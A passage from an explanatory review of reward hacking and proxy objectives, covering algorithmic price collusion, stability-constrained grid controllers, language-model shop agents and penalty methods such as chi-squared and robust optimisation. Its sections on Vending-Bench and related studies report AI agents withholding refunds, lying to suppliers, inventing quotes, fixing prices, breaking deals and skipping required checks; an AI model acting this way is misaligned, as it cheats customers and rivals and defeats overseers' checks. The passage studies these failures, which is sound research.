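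Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept that a punishment rule may respond to price rises. Their stronger evidence is that a better-planned deviation would be profitable. They also paired the agents with a scripted grim-trigger rival that started at a cooperative price. Within four periods, 77 percent of the agents undercut it and permanently lost its cooperation.

However, the audit tested only one discount factor and one memory length, so it doesn't explain why high prices depended on both in the 2023 experiment. The rival's response makes a simple price cut unprofitable but doesn't protect high prices from a competitor that can plan around it. Other papers also disagree on this point. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) repeated the forced cut and suggests that the agents simply return to their usual prices, while *Learning to Charge More* (2025) includes punishment and reward among the ways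 Q-learning firms may sustain high prices.

### New partners and new conditions

If an agent has learned a general rule for punishing undercutting, the rule should also work against new rivals. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested this by matching agents from different training runs, again with learning off. Across 2,000 random matchings, the collusion index fell from 0.669 to 0.134, which corresponds to a drop in the average price from about 1.78 to 1.53. In 7.4 percent of matchings, prices were below the competitive level.

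The new partners failed because they responded poorly to prices other than the ones they had settled on. Differences between their settled prices don't explain the failure, since the index fell just as far, to 0.138, when both agents came from pairs that had settled at the same price. As exploration fades during training, agents spend almost all their time near their settled prices, so many table entries for other situations are based on a few early visits. An unfamiliar partner moves the market into those situations.

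Calvano and colleagues had earlier re-paired trained agents but let them keep learning. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, profits fell from 85 percent of the way between the competitive and monopoly levels to about 20 percent, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of periods. If sellers changed prices every hour, 20,000 periods would take more than two years. A regulator that broke up established pairings could therefore lower prices for a long time, but perhaps not permanently.

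How well a policy transfers to new partners may also depend on what the agent observes. Eschenbaum and co-authors, whose work Lopes de Moraes and De Losso summarise, found a similar collapse with 20 available prices, but high prices survived re-pairing when each agent could see only its own last price. If an agent can't see its rival's prices, less of its policy can depend on that particular rival. The collapse can also occur with a different kind of partner. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), a trained Q-learning seller didn't respond when a language-model seller tried to establish high prices.

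Calvano and colleagues also changed conditions during training by letting one firm enter and leave the market at random, staying for an average of 1,000 or 10,000 periods. The profit measure fell from 85 percent to less than 60 percent, and in fewer than 10 percent of markets were both agents' policies best replies at the prices they actually charged. This shows that high prices can develop in a changing market, but not that agents trained in an unchanging market would keep prices high after a new firm entered.

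### Small changes in the reward

Even with the same partners and conditions, a small change in the reward can make a very different policy optimal. Suppose a building controller can choose between two policies. Policy A uses 100 units of energy and never violates the comfort limits. Policy B uses 90 units but causes 20 violations. The agent minimises

cost = energy + w × violations,

where w is the penalty weight. Policy A always costs 100, and policy B costs 90 + 20w. They are equal at w = 0.5.

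| Penalty weight | Cost of A | Cost of B | Optimal policy | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 100 | 99.8 | B | 20 |
| 0.50 | 100 | 100 | Either | 0 or 20 |
| 0.51 | 100 | 100.2 | A | 0 |

Raising the weight from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the best achievable cost by only 0.2, but it removes all 20 violations. A designer who plots only the cost against the weight would see a smooth line and could miss the change in behaviour. If each violation is as bad for the occupants as using 2 more units of energy, the true cost is 100 for policy A and 130 for policy B.

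Near the switching point, chance can also determine which policy the agent learns. At a weight of 0.49, an agent that overestimated the cost of policy B by more than 0.2 would prefer policy A. Two training runs with the same reward could then produce controllers with very different effects on the occupants.

A change in the weather, like a change in the weight, can change which policy is optimal. Suppose that in a hot month policy A uses 110 units of energy and policy B uses 96, still with 20 violations. The switching point rises from 0.5 to 0.7. With the weight fixed at 0.6, policy A is optimal in an ordinary month and policy B in a hot one, so an agent that retrains every month would start violating the limits when the weather turned hot.

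The agent still switches policies when the designer limits violations. Suppose the designer allows an average of 10 violations and lets the Lagrangian method adjust the weight. When the weight is below 0.5, the agent chooses policy B and exceeds the limit, so the weight rises. When it is above 0.5, the agent chooses policy A and has no violations, so the weight falls. The best solution is to use each policy half the time, for an average of 95 units of energy and 10 violations. But a designer who saves only the policy in use when training stops will get either A or B.

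Intermediate policies make the changes smaller. Suppose policy C uses 94 units of energy with 6 violations. Policy B is then optimal at weights below about 0.29, policy C between 0.29 and 1, and policy A above 1. Designers can look for abrupt changes by training at several nearby weights and comparing energy use and violations separately.

### Stability by design in a power grid

For some physical systems, designers can guarantee stability whatever weights they choose. Researchers have done this for electricity grids, where an unstable controller could contribute to a blackout. When demand exceeds supply, the grid's spinning generators slow and its frequency falls. Batteries and solar farms connect through inverters, electronic devices that can quickly adjust power in response. The usual rule, linear droop, adjusts power in proportion to the change in frequency.

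Cui, Jiang and Zhang (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control*, replaced this rule with small neural networks. Each network observes the frequency at one point in the grid and sets the power adjustment there. Training minimises the largest frequency deviation plus γ times the average squared adjustment, where γ is the weight on control effort, not a discount factor.

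The stability proof uses a Lyapunov function, which gives each state of the system a number that is zero at the resting point and positive elsewhere. If the number keeps falling towards zero wherever the system starts, the system must return to its resting point. A simplified grid with one generator shows how this works:

M × (dω/dt) = −Dω − u(ω)

Here ω is the frequency's deviation from normal, M is the generator's inertia and D is the damping already in the grid. The controller removes power u(ω) from the grid, or adds power if u(ω) is negative. We can use V = ½Mω² as the Lyapunov function. Its rate of change is

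dV/dt = −Dω² − ω × u(ω)

If D is 1, ω is 0.1 and the controller removes 0.3 units of power, the rate is −0.01 − 0.03 = −0.04, so V falls. If the controller adds 0.3 units by mistake, the rate is −0.01 + 0.03 = 0.02, and the deviation grows. This simple grid stays stable as long as the controller never pushes in the wrong direction.

A real grid has many connected generators and may settle at a frequency ω* slightly away from normal. Cui and colleagues therefore use a longer Lyapunov function that includes the energy associated with the angles between generators. Their proof requires

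(ω − ω*) × (u(ω) − u(ω*)) ≥ 0

at every point, which holds for any controller whose output never decreases as frequency rises. They also require zero output at the normal frequency, so the controller does nothing when nothing is wrong.

The networks' design enforces both requirements. Each network's output is a line made of straight segments that passes through zero. Training can change the slopes and the points where the segments meet, but the formula can't produce a downward slope. Every policy the agent can learn therefore meets the condition, whatever the value of γ. The agent can still learn a wide range of policies, because such lines can approximate any bounded, reasonably smooth rising curve through zero.

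### What the grid experiments found

Cui and colleagues tested the controllers in a simulation of the New England grid with 10 generators. They also trained networks without the restriction. The training loss converged, but the grid oscillated widely when these networks controlled it. Training had covered only a finite number of runs, each lasting two simulated seconds, so a good training score didn't guarantee that the grid would settle in other situations.

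The restricted networks kept the grid stable. On average, their loss was about 11 percent lower than that of the best linear droop rule. After a sudden increase in demand, they held the largest frequency deviation to about the same level as linear droop but made smaller power adjustments.

*Lyapunov-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Power System Transient Stability* (2021) adds a stability term to the training loss instead of restricting the network, and likewise finds that a controller trained without this term can be unstable. But an agent trained with the term can still learn an unstable policy if that policy lowers other parts of the loss enough. Restricting the network rules out unstable policies, provided that the assumptions behind the proof hold.

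The proof uses a simplified generator model and assumes that power lines lose no energy, voltages stay constant, and the angles between connected generators stay below 90 degrees. Under these assumptions, the guarantee holds for different generator settings and network layouts. The controller's performance could still fall after a major change to the grid, because Cui and colleagues trained it for one particular grid. They also simulated a more detailed generator model and saw good behaviour, but their proof doesn't cover that model.

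Different physical systems need different restrictions. *Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control* (2021) describes voltage in separate time steps:

new deviation = old deviation − X × adjustment,

where X measures how strongly an adjustment affects voltage. Consider a single location with X = 0.5 and a deviation of 0.04. An adjustment of 0.04 reduces the deviation to 0.02, but an adjustment of 0.2 changes it to −0.06. The second adjustment is in the right direction but so large that it makes the problem worse. A stable controller of this kind must therefore avoid reacting too strongly.

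Later designs allow more kinds of controller. *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Frequency Control* (2022) gives a similar guarantee for controllers that respond to a signal accumulated over time, if costs meet an added condition. *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure* (2025) lets neighbouring controllers share information, so they can jointly meet a looser stability condition instead of each meeting a stricter one alone.

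### Stable, but with the wrong goal

A stable policy can still be optimized for the wrong goal. Cui and colleagues' proof holds for any value of γ, including one that penalizes control effort far too heavily. The controller would then hardly respond to a fault, and the frequency would fall further than necessary before settling. The cost formula also leaves out battery wear, so a controller could keep the grid stable while wearing out its batteries unnecessarily fast.

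Stability can make a bad outcome last longer. In nine out of ten of the pairs of pricing agents that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso studied, prices returned to the same level after any disturbance. For most pairs that level was well above the competitive price, so customers would soon have been overpaying again after a price war.

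## Do language-model agents that run a business behave the same way?

A shop owner can now leave pricing to a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to write useful answers. In simulated markets, such models also arrive at high prices, often within a few dozen periods. But most have never trained in the market where they sell, so when the owner tells them to make a profit, they rely on what they learned elsewhere. Some lie to suppliers or fix prices, and some run the business badly.

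### An instruction in place of a reward

Unlike a Q-learning agent, a prompted language model doesn't change internally while it trades. Each period it receives a prompt with its instructions, a record of recent prices and profits, and usually some notes it wrote earlier, and it replies with a price. It can learn from that record only by reading it. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) points out that a firm can therefore use a language model without costly training for its own market.

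The instruction to maximise profit serves as the proxy reward. Profit is measurable, but it leaves out most of what an owner cares about, such as staying within the law. A prompted agent may follow the instruction further than the owner would like, or follow it badly. However, no training pushes it towards whatever earns the most, so results about growing optimisation pressure, like those of Karwowski and colleagues, don't apply to it directly. They are more relevant to a language model trained on its own sales, because that training reinforces whatever sells.

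### Two wordings, two price levels

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put agents based on GPT-4 into Calvano and colleagues' two-seller market in runs of 300 periods. Each agent received both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 periods, along with its earlier plans. It was given its costs but not the demand formula. The agents couldn't exchange messages and weren't told that the rival was a computer.

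Every agent's instructions made the user's long-run profit the top priority. One version then repeated that the agent shouldn't undermine profitability. The other encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. Fish and colleagues ran each version 21 times. Both led to prices above the competitive level of 1.47. Prices were substantially higher with the first version, sometimes exceeding the monopoly price of 1.93, and total profits were close to the monopoly level.

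An owner could innocently write either version, so what customers pay may depend on a sentence that nobody thought about. Agents with the first version consistently answered yes when Fish and colleagues asked whether undercutting usually sells more, so the reminder about lower prices didn't work by giving agents new information.

The agents' written plans suggest that worry about price wars may have helped keep prices high. Of 88,419 sentences, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. Fish and colleagues restarted the runs from an early period with an agent's plan replaced by a sentence about avoiding price wars, and the agent then set substantially higher prices. This shows that such a plan can cause an agent to raise prices. But fewer than 0.3 percent of the sentences mentioned a price war, so the worry may explain only a small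 part of the price level unless the agents often expressed it in other words.

Fish and colleagues found similar results with GPT-5.2, a much newer model, so the high prices aren't specific to GPT-4. An owner also can't rely on forbidding collusion. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) cites an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and co-authors in which a prompt that prohibited collusion didn't reduce it, but outside enforcement did.

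### Four models in one market

Competing shops may well buy their software from different suppliers, so Lee extended the same market to four sellers and mixed four models: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. Each was its developer's cheapest model, and Lee set their reasoning to the minimum. Lee ran each mixture 20 times for 200 periods, with no communication between sellers.

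With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. The table gives results for the last 50 periods of each run. The profit measure is 0 at the competitive profit and 100 at the monopoly profit. A run counts as settled if prices changed in at most five of those 50 periods.

| Models running the four sellers | Profit measure (%) | Average price | Settled runs (of 20) |
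|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| One of each | 2 | 1.41 | 5 |

A low profit measure doesn't always mean low prices. The GPT sellers earned less than competitive profits because most of their markets drifted so far above the monopoly price that customers stopped buying. Four of the 20 Gemini markets stayed at 3.00, the price the sellers had happened to post in the first period. Each seller in those markets earned about 0.034 per potential customer. By the demand formula, a seller that cut its price to 2.00 would have earned about 0.49, some 14 times as much, but the agents described the situation as a stable cooperative equilibrium that no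 seller had a reason to leave. Customers in these markets paid more than a cartel would have charged because the sellers set prices incompetently.

The opening prices explain much of the outcome. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50, both above the monopoly price. Q-learning agents have to discover high prices, whereas these sellers came down to them from even higher ones and then stopped. After period 30, when a rival undercut a Gemini seller, that seller lowered its own price in the next period only 22 percent of the time. Claude sellers did so 18 percent of the time. Such infrequent retaliation is a weak deterrent to undercutting. Fish and colleagues' GPT-4 agents, by contrast, tended to answer a rival's price cut with cuts that faded over several periods, so different models may keep prices high for different reasons.

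Mixing models didn't reliably lower prices. Markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers earned 73 percent on the profit measure, compared with an average of 48 percent for the all-Gemini and all-DeepSeek markets. The Gemini sellers kept the price up, charging 1.85 on average, but the DeepSeek sellers charged 1.79 and earned more. Gemini earned less than the other model in every pairing with Claude or DeepSeek, so a competition authority looking for the seller that had raised the price would find the one that gained least from it. Lee says Gemini also earned the least in markets with one seller of each model, where Claude finished slightly ahead of DeepSeek.

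Lee acknowledges that the effects of particular mixtures are uncertain, and none remained significant on the main statistical test after correction for testing seven mixtures. GPT sellers had a much clearer effect on stability. Only 11 of the 100 runs with a GPT seller settled, compared with 102 of the 120 without one, and two GPT sellers out of four were enough to keep most markets from settling.

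Sellers can also avoid competing by choosing different products. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) let language models decide how much of several goods to supply, and the models divided the market between them. According to Lee, each firm withdrew from the market for the good that its rival could make more cheaply. This is partly efficient, because the cheaper producer makes each good, but buyers then have only one seller for each good.

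### A real shop that lost money

In 2025, Anthropic let its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Anthropic ran the experiment with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes the instructions, which told the agent to generate profits by stocking popular products and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

The language-model agent in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) ran a business at a loss. Employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes for much less than they cost, and it once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. It was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, but Anthropic concluded that it made too many mistakes to be worth hiring. Selling at a loss is the reverse of proxy exploitation, because profit was the proxy and the agent gave it away. A model trained to be helpful may tend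 to agree when a customer asks for a discount.

In a second phase, Anthropic used newer models, gave the agent software for tracking customers, and opened more machines, including ones in New York and London. Anthropic says that weeks with a loss largely disappeared. The models and the tools changed together, so it's hard to say which helped more. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that people could still manipulate the agent and that it still ran into legal problems.

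Newer agents can also be poor managers. In the *AutoVend* (2026) simulation, one agent stocks 20 vending machines from a shared warehouse and pays for every restocking visit. Four of the five language models tested did worse than a simple rule-based method of stock control.

### Simulated shops that made money

Andon Labs' best-known test is a simulated vending machine. The tasks in the original, *Vending-Bench* (2025), were each simple, but agents often got worse as a run went on. The second version gives an agent $500 and a simulated year of trading, and scores it only on its final bank balance. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged just over $8,000 across five runs, according to Futurism. Claude Opus 5 reached $11,182 in July 2026, according to TechFeed.

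Some of this money came from misconduct. Claude World reports that Opus 4.6 withheld refunds and listed this as a successful strategy in its review of the year. It also falsely told a supplier that it bought only from them, and got 40 percent off. The withheld refunds saved hundreds of dollars, so they explain only a small part of the gain of about $7,500. In a real shop, withholding refunds might have cost more than it saved, because cheated customers can leave, complain publicly or sue, but a simulation includes those costs only if its designers thought of them.

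Misconduct hasn't risen steadily with newer models. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, but less often than its predecessors, and Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports none of the predecessors' other deceptive practices. Opus 4.8 also earned less, though not necessarily because it was more honest, since it did worse on an unrelated test too. A later model, Claude Fable 5, lied again. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, it invented a lower quote from a competing distributor to get a better price. It also planned to turn a rival into a dependent customer whose prices it could dictate.

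In Vending-Bench Arena, a competitive version of Vending-Bench, several agents run machines at the same location and can email one another. Opus 4.6 persuaded all three of its rivals to fix prices. When Fable 5 competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was the only model to start a price agreement. In other simulated businesses, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs. The agents in Fish and colleagues' study and in Lee's had no way to make such a deal. Agreements by email are much closer to the explicit agreements that competition law usually targets.

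The agents didn't always keep their agreements. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price in a July 2026 round and soon sold below it. GPT-5.6 Sol finished first with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. TechFeed makes clear that Opus 5 earned $11,182 when trading alone, though some accounts give that sum as its result in this contest. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* adds that Opus 5 invented supplier bids, broke agreements with rivals and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds.

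An agent can do well without cheating its customers. In an earlier Arena test, GPT-5.5 made more money than Opus 4.7 while refunding every customer and quoting real prices to suppliers, though it too joined price cartels.

It's unclear how much of this would happen in a live business, partly because the models knew they were in a simulation, according to Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*. They may have behaved worse than they would in a real business because they saw it as a game in which lying harms nobody, or better because they expected somebody to check. Andon Labs' co-founder argues that the comparison with a person playing a video game is weak, because it's less clear that models can reliably tell a simulation from reality. Anthropic's office shop sold real goods, and its known problems were mostly gullibility and losses, but it began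 with a much weaker model and had no rival machine to compete with.

Anthropic has also tested how groups of agents work together. In August, Knudsen (2026) reported in *Testet KI-agenters «samarbeidsevner»* that the experiment led to price cooperation and sabotage.

### When the reward stops

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested whether prompted agents that have started to cooperate against the rules stop when the incentive is removed. The task was unrelated to pricing. Two agents each check a piece of code for bugs and then decide whether to accept the other's work. Under the rules, an agent may accept only after reading the other's complete log, which is at least 2,000 characters long. The agents can exchange only two rounds of 200-character messages, too few to share a complete log, so the rules require them to reject.

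An agent earns 10 points for correctly judging whether the other agent's work is right. The work usually is right, so accepting it usually earns the points. The agent sees its points only as text and isn't retrained on them. Cahyono let pairs play until both agents had accepted each other's work in two episodes, then saved the record and continued it under different conditions. The experiment used 15 such records for each of three models.

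| Change after the record was saved | GPT-6-Luna (%) | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (%) | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards continue | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| Rewards stop, agents told | 56 | 100 | 97 |
| Rewards stop, memory wiped | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The figures are the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted work they hadn't properly checked. Pairs that had never received a reward didn't do this at all, so the reward was needed to start the behaviour, but the agents' memory kept it going.

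Erasing part of an agent's memory often did not stop it from breaking the rules. GPT-6-Luna followed the rules again after Cahyono erased its past conversations, but DeepSeek kept breaking them at nearly the same rate whichever part he removed. In a small follow-up with GPT-6-Luna, the agents remembered only their last five episodes, and the rule-breaking faded as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory.

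Cahyono also replaced one agent in each pair with a fresh copy. With rewards off, the newcomer never accepted unchecked work, but its experienced partner still did so in 56 to 99 percent of its verdicts, depending on the model. With rewards on, the pairs often went back to accepting each other's work. Unlike the Q-learning sellers, whose high prices depended on a familiar rival, Cahyono's agents had learned to accept any partner's work based on a summary.

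"Collusion" may be too harsh a word for how this began, since the agents couldn't satisfy the rule and the work they accepted was usually correct. Cahyono accepts that relaxing the rule was a reasonable adaptation at first, but thinks the problem is that the agents kept doing it. When complete logs could fit through the channel, agents that had been accepting summaries read the logs and caught nearly all the faulty work planted for them. In a separate test with GPT-6-Luna, no agent lied to an auditor to protect a partner.

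The persistence may also depend on the task. When five GPT-6-Luna pairs searched databases instead of checking code, telling them that the reward had stopped almost ended the behaviour. Cahyono also tried two simulated markets, but neither allowed a fair test. In one, new sellers opened above the monopoly price, so replacing a seller ended the old price agreement by raising prices further. It is therefore still unknown whether a price agreement between language models would outlast its incentive.

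### Models trained on what sells

Wiping a prompted agent's memory removes what it has learned in the task, because all of it is written there. If a company trains the model itself on its sales, the new habits are stored in the model's weights, and wiping the memory won't remove them.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, to write sales pitches for real electronics products. A model wrote two pitches for each product, and 20 customers simulated by GPT-4o mini each chose one and explained why. The first training method taught the model to imitate the pitch that most customers preferred. The second also taught it to predict the customers' comments. Both models had instructions to stay truthful.

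El and Zou then compared each trained model with its untrained version on 1,024 new products. They used another model, GPT-4o, to look for pitches that misrepresented the product, for example by calling a watch case silicone when the description didn't mention the material.

| Model and training | Contests won against the untrained model (%) | Misleading pitches, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
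| Llama, preferred pitches | 56.3 | 2.28, 2.41 |
| Llama, pitches and comments | 55.9 | 2.28, 2.60 |
| Qwen, preferred pitches | 50.1 | 0.91, 1.43 |
| Qwen, pitches and comments | 50.5 | 0.91, 1.27 |

El and Zou summarise their result as a 6.3 percent increase in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two numbers come from different methods. The method that increased sales by 6.3 percent, winning 56.3 percent of contests, raised misrepresentation by 5.7 percent. The other method's 14 percent rise amounts to about three more misleading pitches among 1,024, few enough that a different set of products might have given another result.

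Deception doesn't explain much of the extra success either. Even if every misleading pitch from Llama had won its contest, that would have added only about 1.3 percentage points to an even score, and Llama gained about 6. Qwen became more misleading but sold hardly any better. Most of Llama's improvement probably came from pitches that were more persuasive without being false, or whose exaggerations were too vague for the check to flag. For example, one trained pitch praised "high-quality materials" that the product description didn't mention.

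Training on approval had a larger effect on social media posts about news stories. Qwen's rate of disinformation rose from 1.66 to 4.79 percent, or from about 17 posts to 49, and it won 57.5 percent of its contests. But Llama's rate fell from 7.78 to 5.53 percent with the same training, and it also became more popular. Rewarding a model for pleasing an audience therefore sometimes makes it less truthful.

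Real customers might not share the simulated customers' tastes, so El and Zou also showed pairs of Llama's pitches to people. The participants preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2 percent), almost the same rate as the simulated customers. They said which description would make them more likely to buy, but they didn't spend money or receive a product, so they couldn't find out whether a claim was false.

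## Which training methods limit proxy exploitation?

A designer who suspects that a reward is faulty can stop training early or write a constraint for every harm. Several other training methods keep the proxy and add another source of information, such as a policy known to be acceptable or people's judgements of finished runs. Each method can fail when the added information is wrong, and each gives up some improvement that an agent with the correct reward could have made.

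### Staying where the proxy can be trusted

Laidlaw and colleagues start from a reference policy, such as the way people already drive. They call a proxy r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r, a number above zero, across the states and actions that the reference policy visits. They define reward hacking as optimising such a proxy and getting a policy with a lower true return than the reference policy. Under this definition, unlike Skalse and colleagues', a reversed ranking counts as hacking only if the trained agent does worse than the reference policy.

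The correlation reveals little about situations that the reference policy rarely reaches, so any guarantee has to depend on how far the new policy's state visitation differs from the old. The chi-squared divergence measures this difference:

χ² = Σ (new frequency)² ÷ (reference frequency) − 1,

summed over all state-action pairs. Suppose we measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the reference policy, and the new policy gains g on the proxy. We can split the proxy into a part that follows the true reward, with weight r, and an unrelated remainder, with weight √(1 − r²). The new policy's gain on the remainder can't exceed √χ², so

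gain in true reward ≥ [g − √(1 − r²) × √χ²] ÷ r

Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train the agent on the proxy minus a penalty proportional to √χ².

In this invented example, the proxy is average speed on the motorway, and the new policy produces more fast traffic than human-like driving does.

| Traffic | Share of time, reference policy | Share of time, new policy | Proxy (standard deviations) |
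|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1/8 | 1/8 | −2 |
| Ordinary | 3/4 | 3/8 | 0 |
| Fast | 1/8 | 1/2 | 2 |

The new policy gains 0.75 on the proxy, and √χ² is about 1.15. If r is 0.8, the formula guarantees a true gain of at least 0.08. If r is 0.5, the formula allows a loss of up to 0.48, so the agent should change its behaviour less.

### Why not a KL penalty on actions?

Developers of language models commonly use a KL penalty on actions, as Zhu and Chang did for hotel prices. But this penalty can stay low even when a small change in actions has a large effect, as with the reduced insulin doses described earlier. Suppose a driving agent makes 1,000 decisions per trip and differs from the reference policy in only one. It always takes an early turn that the reference policy takes 1 percent of the time. The KL divergence is ln(100) = 4.6 for that decision but only 0.0046 when averaged over the trip.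 Yet the agent spends nearly the whole trip on a road that the reference policy seldom uses.

KL divergence also grows slowly as a situation becomes rarer under the reference policy, even when it compares state visitation. Suppose the new policy leaves a car stopped on the slip road half the time. If the reference policy does so 0.1 percent of the time, the KL divergence is 2.8 and √χ² is 16. If the reference policy does so one time in a million, the KL divergence is 6.2 and √χ² is 500. True reward could fall by as much as the larger figure. A situation that rare could have a true reward 1,000 standard deviations below the reference policy's average, and spending half the time there would lower the average true reward by 500 standard deviations.

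The experimental case for χ² over KL is weaker than the theoretical one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report that Laidlaw and colleagues got their best result in the epidemic simulator with a KL penalty on state visitation. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran their own search in the traffic and insulin simulators, the same penalty also did best. The evidence for comparing the states that policies visit, instead of the actions they take, is stronger than the evidence for any particular formula for measuring the difference.

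### Training against the worst plausible reward

The bound above can be improved. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* considers every reward that has correlation r with the proxy under the reference policy, with its average and standard deviation there held fixed. An imagined adversary picks the one that gives the agent's policy the lowest return, and the agent looks for the policy that does best against this choice:

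maximise over policies [minimum over possible true rewards (expected return)]

The adversary's problem has an exact solution. With all rewards in standard deviations, the lowest possible gain is

r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²)

In the traffic example with r = 0.5, this is −0.375, a little less pessimistic than the −0.48 from the first formula. The adversary reaches it by setting the true reward to −2.5 in slow traffic, 0.5 in ordinary traffic and −0.5 in fast traffic. Slow traffic is bad under both this reward and the proxy, which keeps the correlation at 0.5, but fast traffic is now worse than ordinary traffic. The true reward could look like this if traffic is fast because cars are stuck on the slip road. In general, the adversary lowers the reward as far as the correlation allows in states the agent visits more often than the reference policy did.

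Both methods estimate the visit frequencies by training a separate network to distinguish the new policy's states and actions from those of the reference policy. The robust method trains this network more thoroughly, so the researchers also ran the visitation penalty with the more thorough training to separate the effect of better estimates from that of the new objective.

| Task | Reference policy | Visitation penalty | Visitation penalty, better estimates | Robust method |
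|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −799 | −750 |
| Epidemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.06 | −11.01 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.3 | −48.2 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 7.96 | 8.24 |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | Not tested | 16.32 |

The table shows average true reward, where higher is better. In the tomato task, a robot can visit a sprinkler that makes all the tomatoes look watered. In the language-model task, a small reward model stands in for a much larger one.

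The robust method beat the reference policy in all five tasks. It beat the ordinary visitation penalty in the epidemic and insulin tasks but did worse in the traffic, tomato and language tasks. With better visitation estimates, the ordinary penalty nearly matched the robust method in the epidemic and insulin tasks, so almost none of the robust method's advantage there came from its new objective.

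The comparison slightly favours the ordinary penalty, because the researchers chose its strength by looking at the true reward, which a designer couldn't do. When they calculated the strength from Laidlaw and colleagues' formula, for nine values of r between 0.1 and 0.9, the tomato agent scored below 1 every time, compared with 5.96 for the reference policy. In theory, a penalty of the right strength should prevent such a fall, so the cause may be poor estimates of the visit frequencies.

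### How strong is the guarantee?

The robust method did much better on the measure it was built for. The agent's worst-case score improved from about −19,600 to −268 in traffic and from about −5.3 million to −63 in the epidemic task. (These scores leave out runs that reached situations the reference policy never visits, where the worst possible reward has no lower limit.)

Every reward in the adversary's set averages 0 under the reference policy, so the reference policy's worst-case score is 0. All five robust agents scored below that, from −0.10 in the language task to −268 in traffic. An agent that had fully solved the max-min problem would score at least 0, since it could copy the reference policy. The trained agents did improve on the reference policy on the true reward, but the formula didn't guarantee that they would.

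A second version of the method came closer. It assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed, acceleration and distance to the car in front, with no negative weights. This leaves the adversary fewer choices, and the agent's worst-case score was positive, at 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the epidemic task. When the researchers gave the adversary the features of the true reward, including commute time and political cost, the scores fell to −0.12 and −0.17.

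The adversary's weights can also help a designer find a fault. In the epidemic task, the adversary gave political cost a weight of 0.97 against this agent, which had trained without that feature. It could do this only because someone had already added political cost to the list of features.

### Choosing the correlation

The robust method requires choosing a value of r, and a poor choice led to bad results. The researchers trained agents with nine values of r, from 0.1 to 0.9.

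| Task | Values of r that beat the reference policy | Best true reward | Worst true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.3 and 0.4 | −733 | −1,428 |
| Epidemic | 0.7 to 0.9 | −11.01 | −19.27 |
| Insulin (thousands) | 0.7 to 0.9 | −33.3 | −169.3 |
| Watering tomatoes | 0.2 to 0.6 | 8.24 | 0.13 |

Only 13 of the 36 agents did better than the reference policy. Setting r too high makes the agent trust the proxy too much. Setting it too low should be safe, because this makes departures from the reference policy less attractive, but in the insulin task r = 0.1 gave a true reward about twice as bad as the reference policy's. This again suggests that training failed to find the cautious policy that the objective favours.

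A designer who can measure the true reward in some situations can use those measurements to estimate the correlation. If 50 independent measurements give a correlation of 0.4, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.14 to 0.61, much wider than the range that worked in traffic. Narrowing the interval to between 0.3 and 0.4 would take about 1,200 measurements, and more if they came from consecutive moments of the same trips.

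Without such measurements, the researchers suggest starting with a moderate value of r. For their main results, they report choosing the r with the best worst-case score, which can be calculated without knowing the true reward. The chosen values worked well. In the tomato task, however, they used r = 0.4 even though r = 0.2 had a better worst-case score. This may be because the r = 0.4 agent spent much less time in situations that the reference policy never visits.

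### Repairing the reward with comparisons

Penalties for leaving the reference policy can't help much when the best behaviour is far from existing practice. Preference-based reward repair, a method by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, instead adds a correction to the reward. A neural network computes this correction for each transition (a state, an action and the state that follows).

In each round, an agent trains on the current reward. People then compare its runs with runs of the reference policy and say which they prefer. The method fits a new correction to all the judgements so far, and the next round begins. If the reward formula gives two runs totals of R₁ and R₂, the assumed probability that a person prefers the first is

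1 ÷ (1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂))

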